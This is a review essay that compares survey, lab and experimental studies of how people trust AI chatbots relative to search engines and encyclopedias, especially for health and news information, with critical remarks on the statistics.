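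To separate the effects of use and human-likeness, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same. They could ask a random half of a group of occasional users to use ChatGPT daily for a month, which would show how use affects ratings of human-likeness and trust. Or they could give people the same chatbot with a warmer or cooler manner, which would show how human-likeness affects trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran an experiment of the second kind. Their friendlier chatbot seemed more human, but trust in it did not rise in every country.

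### Health questions, where ease and trust come apart

Yun and Bickmore asked 297 people where they looked for health information and what they did with it. Of these, 291 used search engines and 63 used chatbots. Chatbot users tended to be younger, but chatbot use correlated more strongly with a favourable attitude to AI in medicine (0.31) than with age (−0.16).

Of the chatbot users, 12 (19.4%) cross-checked the information and 30 (48.4%) followed the advice. These percentages fit a total of 62 people rather than 63, so one person probably didn't answer. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, even though people gave chatbots and these other sources similar trust ratings. General trust ratings were therefore a poor guide to how often people acted on what they read.

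Yun and Bickmore interpret the lower rate of following advice as caution. That is reasonable, but the low rate of checking does not seem cautious. At least 18 of the 30 people who followed the advice did so without checking it, since only 12 people checked at all. Perhaps people took less important questions to the chatbot and so had little reason to check the answer or act on it. The sample is also small. Only 12 of 62 people checked, so the share of such users who check could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 31 percent.

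People also rarely used AI tools to check what they had found through search engines and health websites; only 5 of 214 did.

*AI chatbots for health information-seeking and self-diagnosis among Saudi university students* (Alzghaibi and Alfuraydan, 2026) analyses answers from 511 students, who rated eight statements comparing chatbots with traditional search engines for health information. They responded to a link on university email lists and social media in April and May 2024, soon after the survey by Mendel and colleagues.

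| Chatbots, compared with search engines | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Mean out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are easier and faster to use | 56.5 | 19.8 | 3.51 |
| Provide more accurate information | 53.6 | 23.4 | 3.47 |
| Are a safer and more transformative source | 52.6 | 21.0 | 3.46 |
| Provide more comprehensive information | 50.6 | 23.0 | 3.43 |
| Outperform search engines | 51.6 | 24.9 | 3.34 |
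| Are my first choice | 46.0 | 30.0 | 3.25 |
| Are what I prefer | 43.6 | 31.6 | 3.13 |
| Have information that I trust more | 40.8 | 31.7 | 3.09 |

All eight statements favour the chatbot, and people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, so the reported level of agreement is probably too high. The ranking of the statements is more informative. "Easier and faster" drew the most agreement and "I trust it more" drew the least, nearly 16 percentage points lower.

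Alzghaibi and Alfuraydan see this as a gap between usefulness and trust. But accuracy came second, and more students called chatbots more accurate than said they trusted them more. Since cognitive trust mostly means believing that a source is accurate, "trust" must have included something else for some students. Part of it may have been privacy, since 60.5 percent worried about what would happen to their personal health information. In written comments, students also said they would trust a chatbot more if health authorities approved it or if its advice matched what doctors say, so their trust seems to depend on who vouches for the chatbot as well as on its accuracy.

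Most of these students did not choose human-like interaction when the researchers asked which features a health chatbot should have. Only 177 chose it, the fewest for any of the six features reported, while 376 chose clear explanations and 374 chose evidence-based responses. A human manner, such as a friendly tone, may still affect people who don't think of it as something they want.

The Saudi results also differ from those of Yazan and colleagues in another way. Students who had used a chatbot to interpret their symptoms did not differ significantly from the others on any of 15 statements about attitudes and trust. This may be because having used a chatbot at least once is a much weaker distinction than using one every day. But the survey also found almost no relationship between using one AI tool and using another, and careless answers would produce the same lack of pattern. The survey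 is therefore weak evidence that use and trust are unrelated.

### What national samples add

All of these surveys reached people who had volunteered for a panel or clicked on a link. Pew instead recruits its panel by sampling US home addresses at random, then weights the answers to match the population. Most people decline at some stage, and the cumulative response rate for the survey behind the June 2026 report was 3 percent. Even so, Pew's panel is much closer to the general public than Prolific's, and it includes people who don't want to use chatbots at all.

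In February 2026, 49 percent of the 5,119 adults in that survey used chatbots, and 86 percent of those users, or 42 percent of all adults, said they searched for information with them. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) mistakenly reported the 42 percent as a share of chatbot users.

Gottfried and colleagues asked the non-users how far each of five possible reasons applied to them. "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason for 45 percent and a minor one for 30 percent. Since non-users were 51 percent of adults, roughly 38 percent of all adults avoid chatbots at least partly because they doubt their accuracy. Surveys of chatbot users leave out nearly all of these people. Lack of interest and worries about personal information were more common major reasons than distrust, cited by 60 and 54 percent of non-users.

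The users weren't especially enthusiastic either. Pew asked them "How much do you enjoy using artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots?", and 11 percent said a great deal, 25 percent a fair amount, 38 percent some, and 25 percent not too much or not at all. These answers fit the mild positive feelings that Mendel and colleagues found. Pew didn't ask the same question about search engines, which people may well enjoy even less.

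Heavier use doesn't always go with a better opinion of AI. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, but 48 percent of them expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. This isn't direct evidence about trust in answers, because someone can find ChatGPT's answers reliable and still fear what AI will do to jobs.

Many people who avoid chatbots still read text from a language model, because search engines now put it above their links. In Pew's August 2026 survey of 5,166 adults, 59 percent said they saw AI summaries often or extremely often, up from 45 percent a year earlier (Eddy, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 2026). Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them.

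Trust in AI summaries was moderate. According to Pew's text in Inland News Today's *Americans increasingly say they see AI summaries in search results* (2026), 58 percent of people who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in the information, but only 7 percent trusted it a lot. Another 41 percent had little or no trust in it.

In August 2025, 53 percent had expressed at least some trust in the summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. People may have grown more confident since then, but the group answering had also changed, because many more people had seen the summaries by 2026. It is also unclear why they trusted the summaries. A summary on a Google page might seem reliable because of Google's name, the links beside it, or people's good opinion of AI.

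In the 2025 survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the summaries. If many people in one party had thought that the summaries favoured the other, the gap would probably have been larger. But people in both parties could still think that the summaries are biased in other ways, such as towards advertisers or Google itself.

People still rely far more on search engines than on chatbots for news. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that about seven in ten adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15 percent get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent in 2025, but only 1 percent prefer to get news from them. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking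 AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8 percent of adults had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections.

These figures measure habit, which is only a rough guide to trust. People may use Google for news because it is already open in their browser. Chatbots and search engines are also becoming harder to compare, since someone who uses a search engine to check a story may read only an AI summary. Lieb found in *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) that people click on fewer links when a summary appears.

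Among people who ever get news from chatbots, 57 percent told Pew that they at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. That could mean that the chatbots make many mistakes, that the users are alert, or both, but it doesn't show that the users can reliably spot the mistakes. Plainspoke's *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (2026), a news digest that summarised the survey, reports that only 29 percent found it easy to tell what was true, while 36 percent found it difficult and 34 percent weren't sure.

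People who use AI for health information seem more confident than those who get news from chatbots. ABC News describes a KFF poll from June 2026 in which 29 percent of Americans used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, and 56 percent of these users were confident that they could tell true from false. The two polls aren't directly comparable, because the KFF result is about regular users' confidence, while the other is about whether anyone who ever got news from a chatbot found it easy to judge. People can be confident that they can do something without finding it easy. Neither poll tested whether people were right about their own ability.

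### When search engines seemed unbiased

In a 2012 Pew survey, many Americans called search engines fair and unbiased, although search engines already showed advertisements and ranked pages with a formula that users couldn't inspect. People may have been applying the machine heuristic to Google then, as some seem to apply it to ChatGPT now.

The 2012 Pew survey and the 2024 survey by Mendel and colleagues can't establish that search engines have lost their reputation for fairness. Pew asked whether search engines were fair, while Mendel and colleagues compared ratings of search engines and chatbots for health questions. People could still find search engines fairly unbiased and find chatbots even more so. The 2012 result does show that people can think of a machine as fair even if it has no chat window and doesn't seem human.

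## Studies in which people search with a chatbot and with a search engine

Some studies have people use the tools and rate them straight afterwards, whereas surveys rely on people's memories. Most of these studies found that people worked faster with the chatbot or enjoyed it more. The results on trust are mixed. In a small study of health questions, people trusted ChatGPT more than Google. One of the earliest experiments found no clear difference, and in the largest study people preferred Google even though they were more likely to get the right answer with ChatGPT.

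### An early experiment with imitation tools

Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) built two websites for *ChatGPT vs. Google*. One imitated ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, and the other imitated Google and used Google's own results. They recruited 112 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of the sites. After attention checks, 48 remained in the ChatGPT group and 47 in the Google group. Participants were not allowed to use any other tool or answer from their own knowledge.

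Participants did three tasks, each worth ten points. The first was to name the first woman in space and give her age when she flew. Everyone in the ChatGPT group got full marks. The Google group averaged 8.19, as people often picked the wrong name from an article that mentioned several. The second task was to list five websites for booking a flight from Phoenix to Cincinnati. Both groups scored close to ten, but many of the chatbot's links led only to a homepage. When only links to the right route were counted, the Google group scored 8.88 and the ChatGPT group 5.00.

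In the third task, which was to check three statements from a news article, the ChatGPT group scored much lower than the Google group (5.83 against 8.37). One statement gave the wrong closing date for the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. GPT-3.5 confirmed the wrong date when Xu and colleagues asked whether the statement was true, but gave the right dates when they asked when the summit took place. Over all three tasks, the groups scored about the same, 8.55 for ChatGPT and 8.77 for Google.

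The ChatGPT group reported spending 11.4 minutes on the tasks, compared with 18.8 for the Google group. They also liked their tool more.

| Rating (1 to 7) | ChatGPT group | Google group | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information quality | 5.90 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Enjoyment | 5.87 | 4.74 | Yes |
| Usefulness | 6.19 | 5.30 | Yes |
| Satisfaction | 6.06 | 5.27 | Yes |
| Ease of use | 6.00 | 5.57 | No |
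| Trust | 5.38 | 5.30 | No |

People who did worse at fact-checking gave their tool a higher rating for information quality, probably because of what the rating measured. Its three questions were about useless information, too much information, and not finding what one was looking for. A page of ten links will usually draw more complaints about these than a single paragraph, whether or not the paragraph is true.

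Two of the four trust questions asked how far people relied on the tool or counted on it during the tasks, but the rules had left them no alternative. Judging by the published statistics, trust ratings varied unusually little from person to person, as one would expect if the rules largely determined the answers. Their standard deviation was about half a point, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 points for the other ratings. The equal trust scores are therefore weak evidence that people found the two tools equally believable. They also don't show greater trust in ChatGPT, although *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence of it.

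The performance results are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 answered without searching the web. The ratings may be more relevant today, since a single organised answer is still less cluttered than a list of links.

### More trust in ChatGPT's health answers

For *Trusting the Search*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) had 21 people in a university lab each research three health questions with Google and three with ChatGPT, varying which tool came first. The questions, such as "How can I lower my heart rate?", came from a Yahoo forum and covered general facts, treatments and symptoms. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 without web access. Participants could rephrase their queries and ask follow-ups until they were satisfied with an answer.

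After each question, participants rated the information on eleven items, including whether it appeared objective. After finishing with a tool, they rated the tool on fifteen items. Trust in the information averaged 4.05 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 3.77 for Google, and trust in the tool averaged 3.58 for ChatGPT and 3.31 for Google. Both differences were statistically significant, and the gap in trust in the information was similar for all three kinds of question. However, participants were about equally willing to use the two tools for health questions in future (3.52 for ChatGPT and 3.57 for Google).

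Sun and colleagues also looked at whether people who trusted a tool's information more trusted the tool itself more. The correlation was 0.61 for Google, but only 0.28 for ChatGPT, which was not significant. The researchers suggest that people have a longstanding relationship with Google but are still forming an opinion of ChatGPT, so they judge its answers separately from the tool itself.

That may be right, but 21 people are too few to show it. The true correlation for ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, a range that includes the figure for Google. One correlation was significant and the other wasn't, but that doesn't mean the difference between them was significant. The questionnaire about the tools was also rather unreliable, as people's answers to its items were not very consistent with each other (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.62, against 0.95 for the questionnaire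 about information). Its designers wrote it for health websites, and some items may suit a search engine better than a chatbot.

The interviews afterwards are more informative about why people trusted the answers. Participants liked ChatGPT's orderly structure, which explained the disease first and then the symptoms, and they liked being able to describe a problem at length. One had typed a whole paragraph about a sore foot and said that "Google would never understand that". Ten of the 21 mentioned the amount of commercial information on Google, which fits Mendel and colleagues' finding that search results seem to serve advertisers.

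Participants also complained about ChatGPT, mainly about its missing or invented references. One had looked up the article identifiers it supplied and found that all of them were wrong, though the results "pretend to be quite reliable". An answer full of "maybe" lowered trust, but so did one that sounded too certain, because in medicine "it's never so straightforward". One person thought a human manner would seem unprofessional in an answer about a mathematical formula.

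Unlike ChatGPT, Google also gave people access to sources they trusted. Nineteen participants expressed high trust in official sources, such as the website of Britain's National Health Service, or in Google Scholar. Several wanted to use ChatGPT for a first overview and then go to Google for the details. Sun and colleagues call ChatGPT a "stepping stone" rather than a substitute. They did not check whether ChatGPT's answers were correct, so the study does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

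### What people look at when they judge an answer

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues watched 30 adults aged 18 to 39 use Google and Bing-Chat over Zoom, then interviewed them for about an hour. The first task was to advise a friend with little money who was thinking of buying an expensive juice "detox" kit. For the second, participants picked one of ten topics, such as Ritalin for children or radiation from wireless routers. They gave a recommendation before searching, so the researchers could see what they already believed, and again after using each tool.

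On Google, everyone used at least three sources, and 23 people opened official ones even when these were not at the top of the results. With Bing-Chat, half of the participants clicked on the sources it listed. They were mainly checking whether the chatbot had summarised those pages correctly, not whether independent sources agreed, so an accurate summary of an unreliable website would pass the check.

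With both tools, the same sixteen participants showed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. One man was convinced from the start that people should use only reusable utensils. He typed "bamboo utensils disadvantages" into Google and later asked Bing-Chat, "What are the disadvantages of bamboo utensils?" Both tools let people ask slanted questions, and neither seems to have made these sixteen participants more open-minded.

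Twelve people relied on the machine heuristic, all of them when using Bing-Chat. The man with the bamboo utensils said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" Another participant said, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave." A third trusted Bing-Chat because she thought it was a search engine made specially for such questions.

These remarks are mostly about knowledge rather than objectivity, and someone can think a chatbot knows everything without having a view on whether it is impartial. The contrast with Google may also be smaller than it looks, because participants trusted Google to put good sources near the top, which is also trust in a machine. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues did not count this as the heuristic, partly because people still scrolled down and chose for themselves. It seems safer to conclude that people defer to a machine more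 readily when it writes the answer than when it ranks other people's pages.

Participants were much more sceptical in the interviews that Sundar and Jung described to Penn State News. They mostly went to Google first and Wikipedia second. They used ChatGPT for tasks such as improving their writing or formatting a résumé, and when they did search with it, they didn't trust the results. Sundar calls the study very small and preliminary, and points out that most participants worked or studied in higher education, where they had heard a lot about generative AI's failings.

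People gave different reasons for trusting each platform. They liked Google for the diversity of its results, and Wikipedia because anyone who spots a mistake can correct it. With ChatGPT, they liked being able to have a human conversation, which increased their trust, according to Jung. Unlike a pleasant conversation, diverse results and open correction are reasons to expect accurate information, at least on average. Follow-up questions can still help someone notice a gap or a contradiction, if they think to ask.

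### How remote the task feels

People may prefer a chatbot for some tasks and a search engine for others, even on the same subject. In *Understanding How Psychological Distance Influences User Preferences in Conversational versus Web Search*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 128 Americans who planned an imaginary week abroad. According to construal level theory, people think about remote events in general terms and near ones in concrete detail. Someone leaving next week wants train times, while someone who might go next year wants to know which cities are worth visiting. A chatbot's overview should suit the later traveller better.

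The researchers made the trip feel near or far in one of four ways: the destination (a nearby or distant country), the date (next week or next year), the traveller (a close friend or a stranger on a forum), or how likely the trip was (tickets already booked, or just a possibility). This made eight groups of 16 people. Everyone first planned a trip with a web search tool, then one to a different country with a chatbot running on GPT-4. The table shows one average for the four near groups and one for the four far groups.

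| Average rating | Near: web search | Near: chatbot | Far: web search | Far: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility (1 to 100) | 79.0 | 74.9 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

For near trips, web search seemed slightly more credible in all four groups, but none of the differences was significant. For far trips, the chatbot seemed significantly more credible in all four. The share who would choose the chatbot for similar tasks rose from about 70 percent to 87.5 percent. The technology was the same throughout, so a researcher could make either tool look more credible by choosing a different trip.

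The fixed order could have inflated the chatbot's overall popularity, because people had already planned one trip by the time they reached the chatbot and may have been glad not to open more websites. But that doesn't easily explain why the chatbot did better for far trips than near ones, since both sets of groups used the tools in the same order.

When participants explained their choice, 58 said the chatbot was less work and 43 said it was faster. Only 18 mentioned its conversational manner, including one who said "it feels like having a conversation with a human". Seven people preferred web search because they considered the chatbot inaccurate, while twelve thought they were more likely to run into misinformation on the web.

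### Larger and later studies

In the largest comparison, *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 1,526 Americans do practical search tasks with either ChatGPT or Google and tracked their behavior. The ChatGPT users were faster, more likely to find the correct solution, and much less likely to visit primary web sources. Participants still said they preferred Google, and preference for ChatGPT depended more on personality.

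This is a good reason not to treat performance, enjoyment and preference as the same thing. Each person in the study searched with one tool, so their stated preferences probably also reflected years of using Google outside the study. Habit is a good reason to prefer a tool, but the habit may not last, and people who prefer the familiar tool can still think well of the alternative.

*How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Bing Chat with ordinary Bing search. Bing Chat took less effort and gave people a better experience, and its answers seemed no less credible. According to Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, participants were more satisfied with Bing Chat across all 24 tasks and felt more successful with it, but they performed no better.

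In *From Search to Dialogue*, Schätzle, Walenta and Buxmann (2026) had 120 people do learning tasks with both ChatGPT and Google. People again had a better experience with ChatGPT, and were more satisfied with their learning when they used it. Those who had a better experience also gave fewer "don't know" answers in a quiz and scored higher. This could mean that a pleasant tool helps people learn, or that people enjoy a tool more when they are learning successfully.

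The tools in these studies can be older than the publication dates suggest. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues published in 2026 but collected their data in the summer of 2023, and Liang and colleagues' 2025 paper is about a product that Microsoft has since renamed. Still, chatbots' advantage in effort and enjoyment has appeared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bing Chat, with and without citations, so it probably doesn't depend on one version. It may shrink now that Google puts an AI summary above its links and lets people ask follow-up questions, because Google then saves people the same work as a chatbot.

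### Why a trust gap appeared in the lab but not in the survey

Sun and colleagues found more trust in ChatGPT than in Google, while Mendel and colleagues found no significant difference in their survey. Chance may explain much of this discrepancy. Sun and colleagues measured a gap of 0.27 points in trust in the tool, but with 21 people, the true gap could plausibly be as small as 0.05 or as large as 0.49. Given how much the ratings varied, a measured gap below about 0.22 would not have been significant, so a study this small can detect a modest difference only when chance makes it look larger. A slight advantage for ChatGPT, near the bottom of the plausible range, would be compatible with both studies.

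The participants also differed. Sun and colleagues recruited on campus, and of their 21 participants, 15 were aged 18 to 24 and 15 already used conversational agents often. In the US survey that separated daily from occasional ChatGPT users, only the daily users trusted ChatGPT more than Google, so one would expect a young group with many chatbot users to show the same gap. But the Penn State participants were also highly educated, and they were wary of ChatGPT, so education alone doesn't predict much about trust.

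The choice of questions probably favoured ChatGPT as well. Someone else's forum question about allergies is remote in the sense Yang and colleagues studied, because the answer doesn't affect the participant's own life. It is also general enough for a model to answer well without looking anything up. Survey respondents were thinking of their own health, and sometimes of insurance or appointments, where a chatbot without web access is little help. Nobody has tested whether the travel result also holds for health questions, but a study could easily do so by having people research both their own symptoms and a stranger's.

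People in the lab and people answering surveys may also have been rating different things. In the lab they had just read a clear, well-organised answer, and most of the trust items were about that answer or the experience of getting it. A survey question about ChatGPT in general also reminds people of news stories about invented citations, and of mistakes from months ago. The lab results fit this explanation, since participants rated ChatGPT's information about half a point higher than ChatGPT itself. But the same was true of Google, and the two ratings came from different questionnaires.

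Novelty could raise or lower the ratings. The excitement of trying a new tool could raise scores for enjoyment, and people who have used it for an hour have had little chance to catch it in a mistake. But unfamiliarity makes some people cautious. Most participants in the study by Dabran-Zivan and colleagues had little experience with generative AI, so their deference to Bing-Chat may have been a first reaction, and a single session can't show whether such reactions last. Being watched probably also makes people more careful than usual, and few people consult three sources every time they look something up at home.

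None of these studies can show which feature of the chatbot led to the higher ratings. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) points out that when researchers assign people to different tools, those people also see different information. Someone who trusts ChatGPT's answer about dry eyes more than Google's results may do so because the answer is conversational, has no advertisements, or explains dry eyes better.

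## Experiments that keep the text and change its format or label

Researchers can test the effect of presentation by giving everyone the same text. If one group reads a paragraph about dry eyes in a chat window and another reads it on an encyclopedia page, any difference in their ratings must come from the presentation or from chance. Researchers can also plant errors in the text to measure how well readers tell accurate passages from inaccurate ones, as well as how credible they find the text.

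A text's format is how it appears, for example as a chat reply that types itself out or as a page with headings. Its label identifies who or what wrote it. In everyday use the two change together, because a ChatGPT window both looks like a conversation and makes clear that a machine is answering. But their effects seem to differ, since conversational formats can make errors harder to notice, while an AI label tends to lower trust a little.

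### Planted errors in ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia

Anderl and colleagues wrote short answers to general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank and what to do if you meet a wolf. Each answer had an accurate version and one with two to four mistakes. Some mistakes were factual, and others were contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises so that the wolf won't notice you.

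Two experiments in 2023 had final samples totalling 1,222 people in Britain. Each person got all the answers in one format, which was either a Wikipedia page, a video of ChatGPT typing its reply, or a video of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, speaking. Half the answers each person saw contained mistakes. The first experiment used six questions and the real brands. The second used four questions, and about half the participants saw unbranded imitations.

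People generally rated the accurate answers as more credible, but the gap depended on the format.

| Difference in discernment | First experiment (556 people) | Second experiment (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia better than voice assistant | Yes (P < 0.001) | Yes (P = 0.008) |
| Chatbot better than voice assistant | Yes (P = 0.02) | Not significant (P = 0.665) |
| Encyclopedia better than chatbot | Not significant (P = 0.212) | Yes (P = 0.029) |

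People spotted errors significantly better on the encyclopedia page than in the chat only in the second experiment, although the abstract gives the impression that they always did. Converting the P values suggests that the encyclopedia's advantage over the chatbot was about 0.13 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second, or 0.19 and 0.25 if the researchers had already adjusted the P values for multiple comparisons. The two results don't conflict, because experiments of this size are too imprecise to separate such similar estimates. Together they point to an advantage of very roughly 0.2, the smallest difference that the researchers had decided, before the second experiment, to treat as important.

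The second experiment dropped the questions about wolves and about the number of bones in the body, but that probably doesn't explain why it found a difference. In the first experiment, people in the chatbot and voice groups rated the wrong answer about bones as slightly more credible than the right one. Keeping that question would have made the encyclopedia look better by comparison, so dropping it should have made an effect of format harder to find.

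Brand names made no detectable difference to the effect of format either, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the reputation of ChatGPT or Wikipedia. Readers also weren't simply favouring the source they respected most, the encyclopedia.

Anderl and colleagues think that reading helps people catch errors because they can go back over a sentence, while conversation makes them less watchful. A chatbot combines text with conversation, which would put it between the encyclopedia and the voice assistant. This is plausible, although the chatbot did about as well as the encyclopedia in the first experiment and about as badly as Alexa in the second. The chatbot group also had to follow a video, while the encyclopedia group had the whole page in front of them, so some of the difference could come from the moving text rather than from any social effect.

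About 7 percent of the people recruited for each experiment admitted looking up the answers online, and the researchers excluded them. This share did not differ significantly between formats. The results describe people who judge a text by reading or listening to it, without checking it online.

### Why errors might be harder to notice in a chat

After the last answer, participants rated how much they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being (social presence), how easy the information was to take in (processing fluency), how much they enjoyed it, and how much mental effort they put in. The table compares the chatbot with the encyclopedia.

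| Average rating | First: chatbot | First: encyclopedia | Second: chatbot | Second: encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence (1 to 7) | 3.72 | 2.49 | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| Processing fluency (1 to 7) | 5.95 | 5.97 | 5.77 | 5.90 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.96 | 5.24 | 4.99 | 4.53 |
| Mental effort (0 to 100) | 85.1 | 85.9 | 75.2 | 72.8 |

Only social presence was clearly higher for the chatbot in both experiments. The difference was more than half a standard deviation, although the chatbot's average was still below the midpoint of the scale. The chatbot did not differ significantly in fluency or effort, and it was significantly more enjoyable only in the second experiment. Social presence is therefore the most likely of these impressions to make errors harder to notice in a chat, if any of them does.

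The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a format goes with a stronger impression, such as social presence, and whether that impression goes with higher credibility. The analysis found both links for social presence in both experiments. People found Alexa harder to follow, and texts that were harder to follow seemed less credible, so differences in fluency counted against Alexa. Differences in enjoyment also counted against the credibility of the conversational formats in the first experiment but made no significant contribution in the second.

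This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The main comparison grouped ChatGPT with Alexa, so we can learn little from it about chatbots alone. Social presence also predicted credibility rather than discernment, and a feeling that makes every text more believable need not make errors harder to find. Finally, people rated social presence after judging the texts, so finding an answer convincing might have led them to feel that an intelligent being was behind it. Anderl and colleagues warn against reading the analysis as proof of causation. They suggest changing social presence directly, for instance by reminding readers that humans wrote the encyclopedia text or making the voice more mechanical.

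### Health claims in an article, a chat and a forum

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a larger effect with health claims. They took four claims from a fact-checking service. The two true claims were that warm foot baths can help reduce a fever and that vitamin C does not prevent infections. The two false ones were that drinking urine has health benefits and that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Readers rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

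| Format | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article (141 people) | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation (146) | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post (118) | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The credibility gap between true and false claims was about half as large in the ChatGPT format as in the article. True claims scored about the same in every format, while false claims scored 0.38 points higher in the ChatGPT format and 0.66 points higher in the forum than in the article. Average credibility did not differ significantly between the article and the ChatGPT format.

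"Gained credibility" here means that people doubted the false claims less. Even in the forum, the average rating for false claims was below the neutral midpoint of 3, and readers in all three groups could tell true claims from false ones to some extent. Familiarity may explain part of this ability, since the false claims seemed newer to readers and they were less inclined to believe claims they hadn't seen before.

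False claims gained at least as much credibility in the forum format, where people were supposedly talking to people, as in the ChatGPT format. This suggests that conversation matters more than AI. If only the ChatGPT format had made the claims more credible, the cause might have been something about AI, such as the machine heuristic.

However, the formats differed in other ways. The forum post showed votes and a username that suggested expertise in health, which might have made a dubious claim more believable. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, which perhaps made a text about drinking urine look like clickbait and made readers wary. If so, the article format improved discernment, rather than the chat format reducing it. Testing a plain-text version without any of these features would help to decide between these explanations.

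The loss of discernment between article and chat was about half a standard deviation by the same rough method, more than twice the estimate from the British experiments. Different tasks may be one reason. Anderl and colleagues hid small mistakes in mostly correct answers, which people could miss if they didn't read closely. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used texts whose main claim was false, so careful reading helped less and general suspicion probably helped more. Their participants were also mostly Polish students, four fifths of them women, and with only two false texts, one unusual topic could have strongly affected the result.

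Everyone in this study saw still images. The ChatGPT group didn't see the text appearing as if typed and could reread it as freely as the others, so the typing effect can't be the only reason errors are harder to notice in a chat.

### An early study without errors

*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) found no significant difference in credibility between three formats. In July 2023, 606 people read about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate in an imitation of ChatGPT, in an imitation of Wikipedia, or as plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 on a five-point scale for all three formats.

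This result is compatible with the later studies. The texts contained no major errors, so format could not have affected whether readers noticed them, and Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also found that format made little difference with true texts. The ratings were also already high, which left little room for format to raise them.

The study is more useful for separating the effect of the writing from the effect of the interface. In every format, each person read two Wikipedia texts and two ChatGPT texts of about the same length. Readers found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging, and read them faster, but did not rate them as significantly more competent or trustworthy. This suggests that ease of reading has only a small effect on how credible a text seems when the alternative is an edited encyclopedia article. However, the ChatGPT texts came from GPT-3.5, and newer models write differently.

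### What an AI label does

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral of MIT showed 4,927 Americans the same answers, presented either as AI search or as ordinary search. The sample matched the US population fairly closely on age, gender and ethnicity. The answers came from Google's AI summaries in January 2024 and covered nine questions, including whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. The researchers told one group that generative AI had produced the answers. They showed another group the same words laid out as a featured snippet, a boxed answer that Google normally takes from a web page, and said that AI had not produced them.

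Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less, but the difference was only 0.043 points on a seven-point scale, and it is doubtful that the difference was real. Their ordinary test treated each person's nine ratings as independent evidence, although a person who gives one generous rating will probably give others. They also ran a second test that reshuffled which people belonged to which group, and its P value was 0.272, far from significant. This result implies a plausible range from about 0.03 points in favour of AI search to 0.12 points against it. The AI label might lower trust slightly, but it can't have had a large effect on these answers.

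The evidence on sharing is stronger. People were 0.141 points less willing to pass an answer on to a friend when they thought AI had written it, and this difference remained significant in the second test. Perhaps people hold an answer to a higher standard when their reputation is involved, or think the friend could just as easily ask the AI.

The label's effect also varied by question. It significantly lowered trust for only one of the nine, about government policy against inflation. That answer happened to be badly wrong, because it included measures against falling prices, such as cutting taxes and spending more. An AI label might therefore make people more suspicious of wrong answers. With nine questions, one such result could easily be chance, but the idea would be worth testing with planted errors.

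Li and Aral measured trust as the average of five ratings: how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased an answer seemed, with the bias rating reversed. They do not report bias separately, so the average could hide an effect on it. For example, if an AI label lowered each of the other four ratings by 0.1 but made the answer seem 0.2 less biased, the average would fall by 0.04, almost exactly the drop they found.

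There is no evidence that this happened, but the bias ratings did follow a different pattern from the rest. A factor analysis measures how closely each rating follows what all five have in common. Accuracy scored between 0.91 and 0.95, while lack of bias scored only between 0.42 and 0.56. People apparently can find an answer accurate and still think it slanted. Some may also have overlooked that "biased" was the only negative word in the list. The study's data are public, so other researchers may be able to analyze the ratings separately.

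Other studies find that AI labels have small negative effects. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), health information labelled as coming from AI scored 3.82 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.04 when the label named human professionals, regardless of who wrote it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults and found that a label lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. It also notes that earlier experiments disagreed, possibly because they relied on volunteers from online panels.

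### References raise trust, even bad ones

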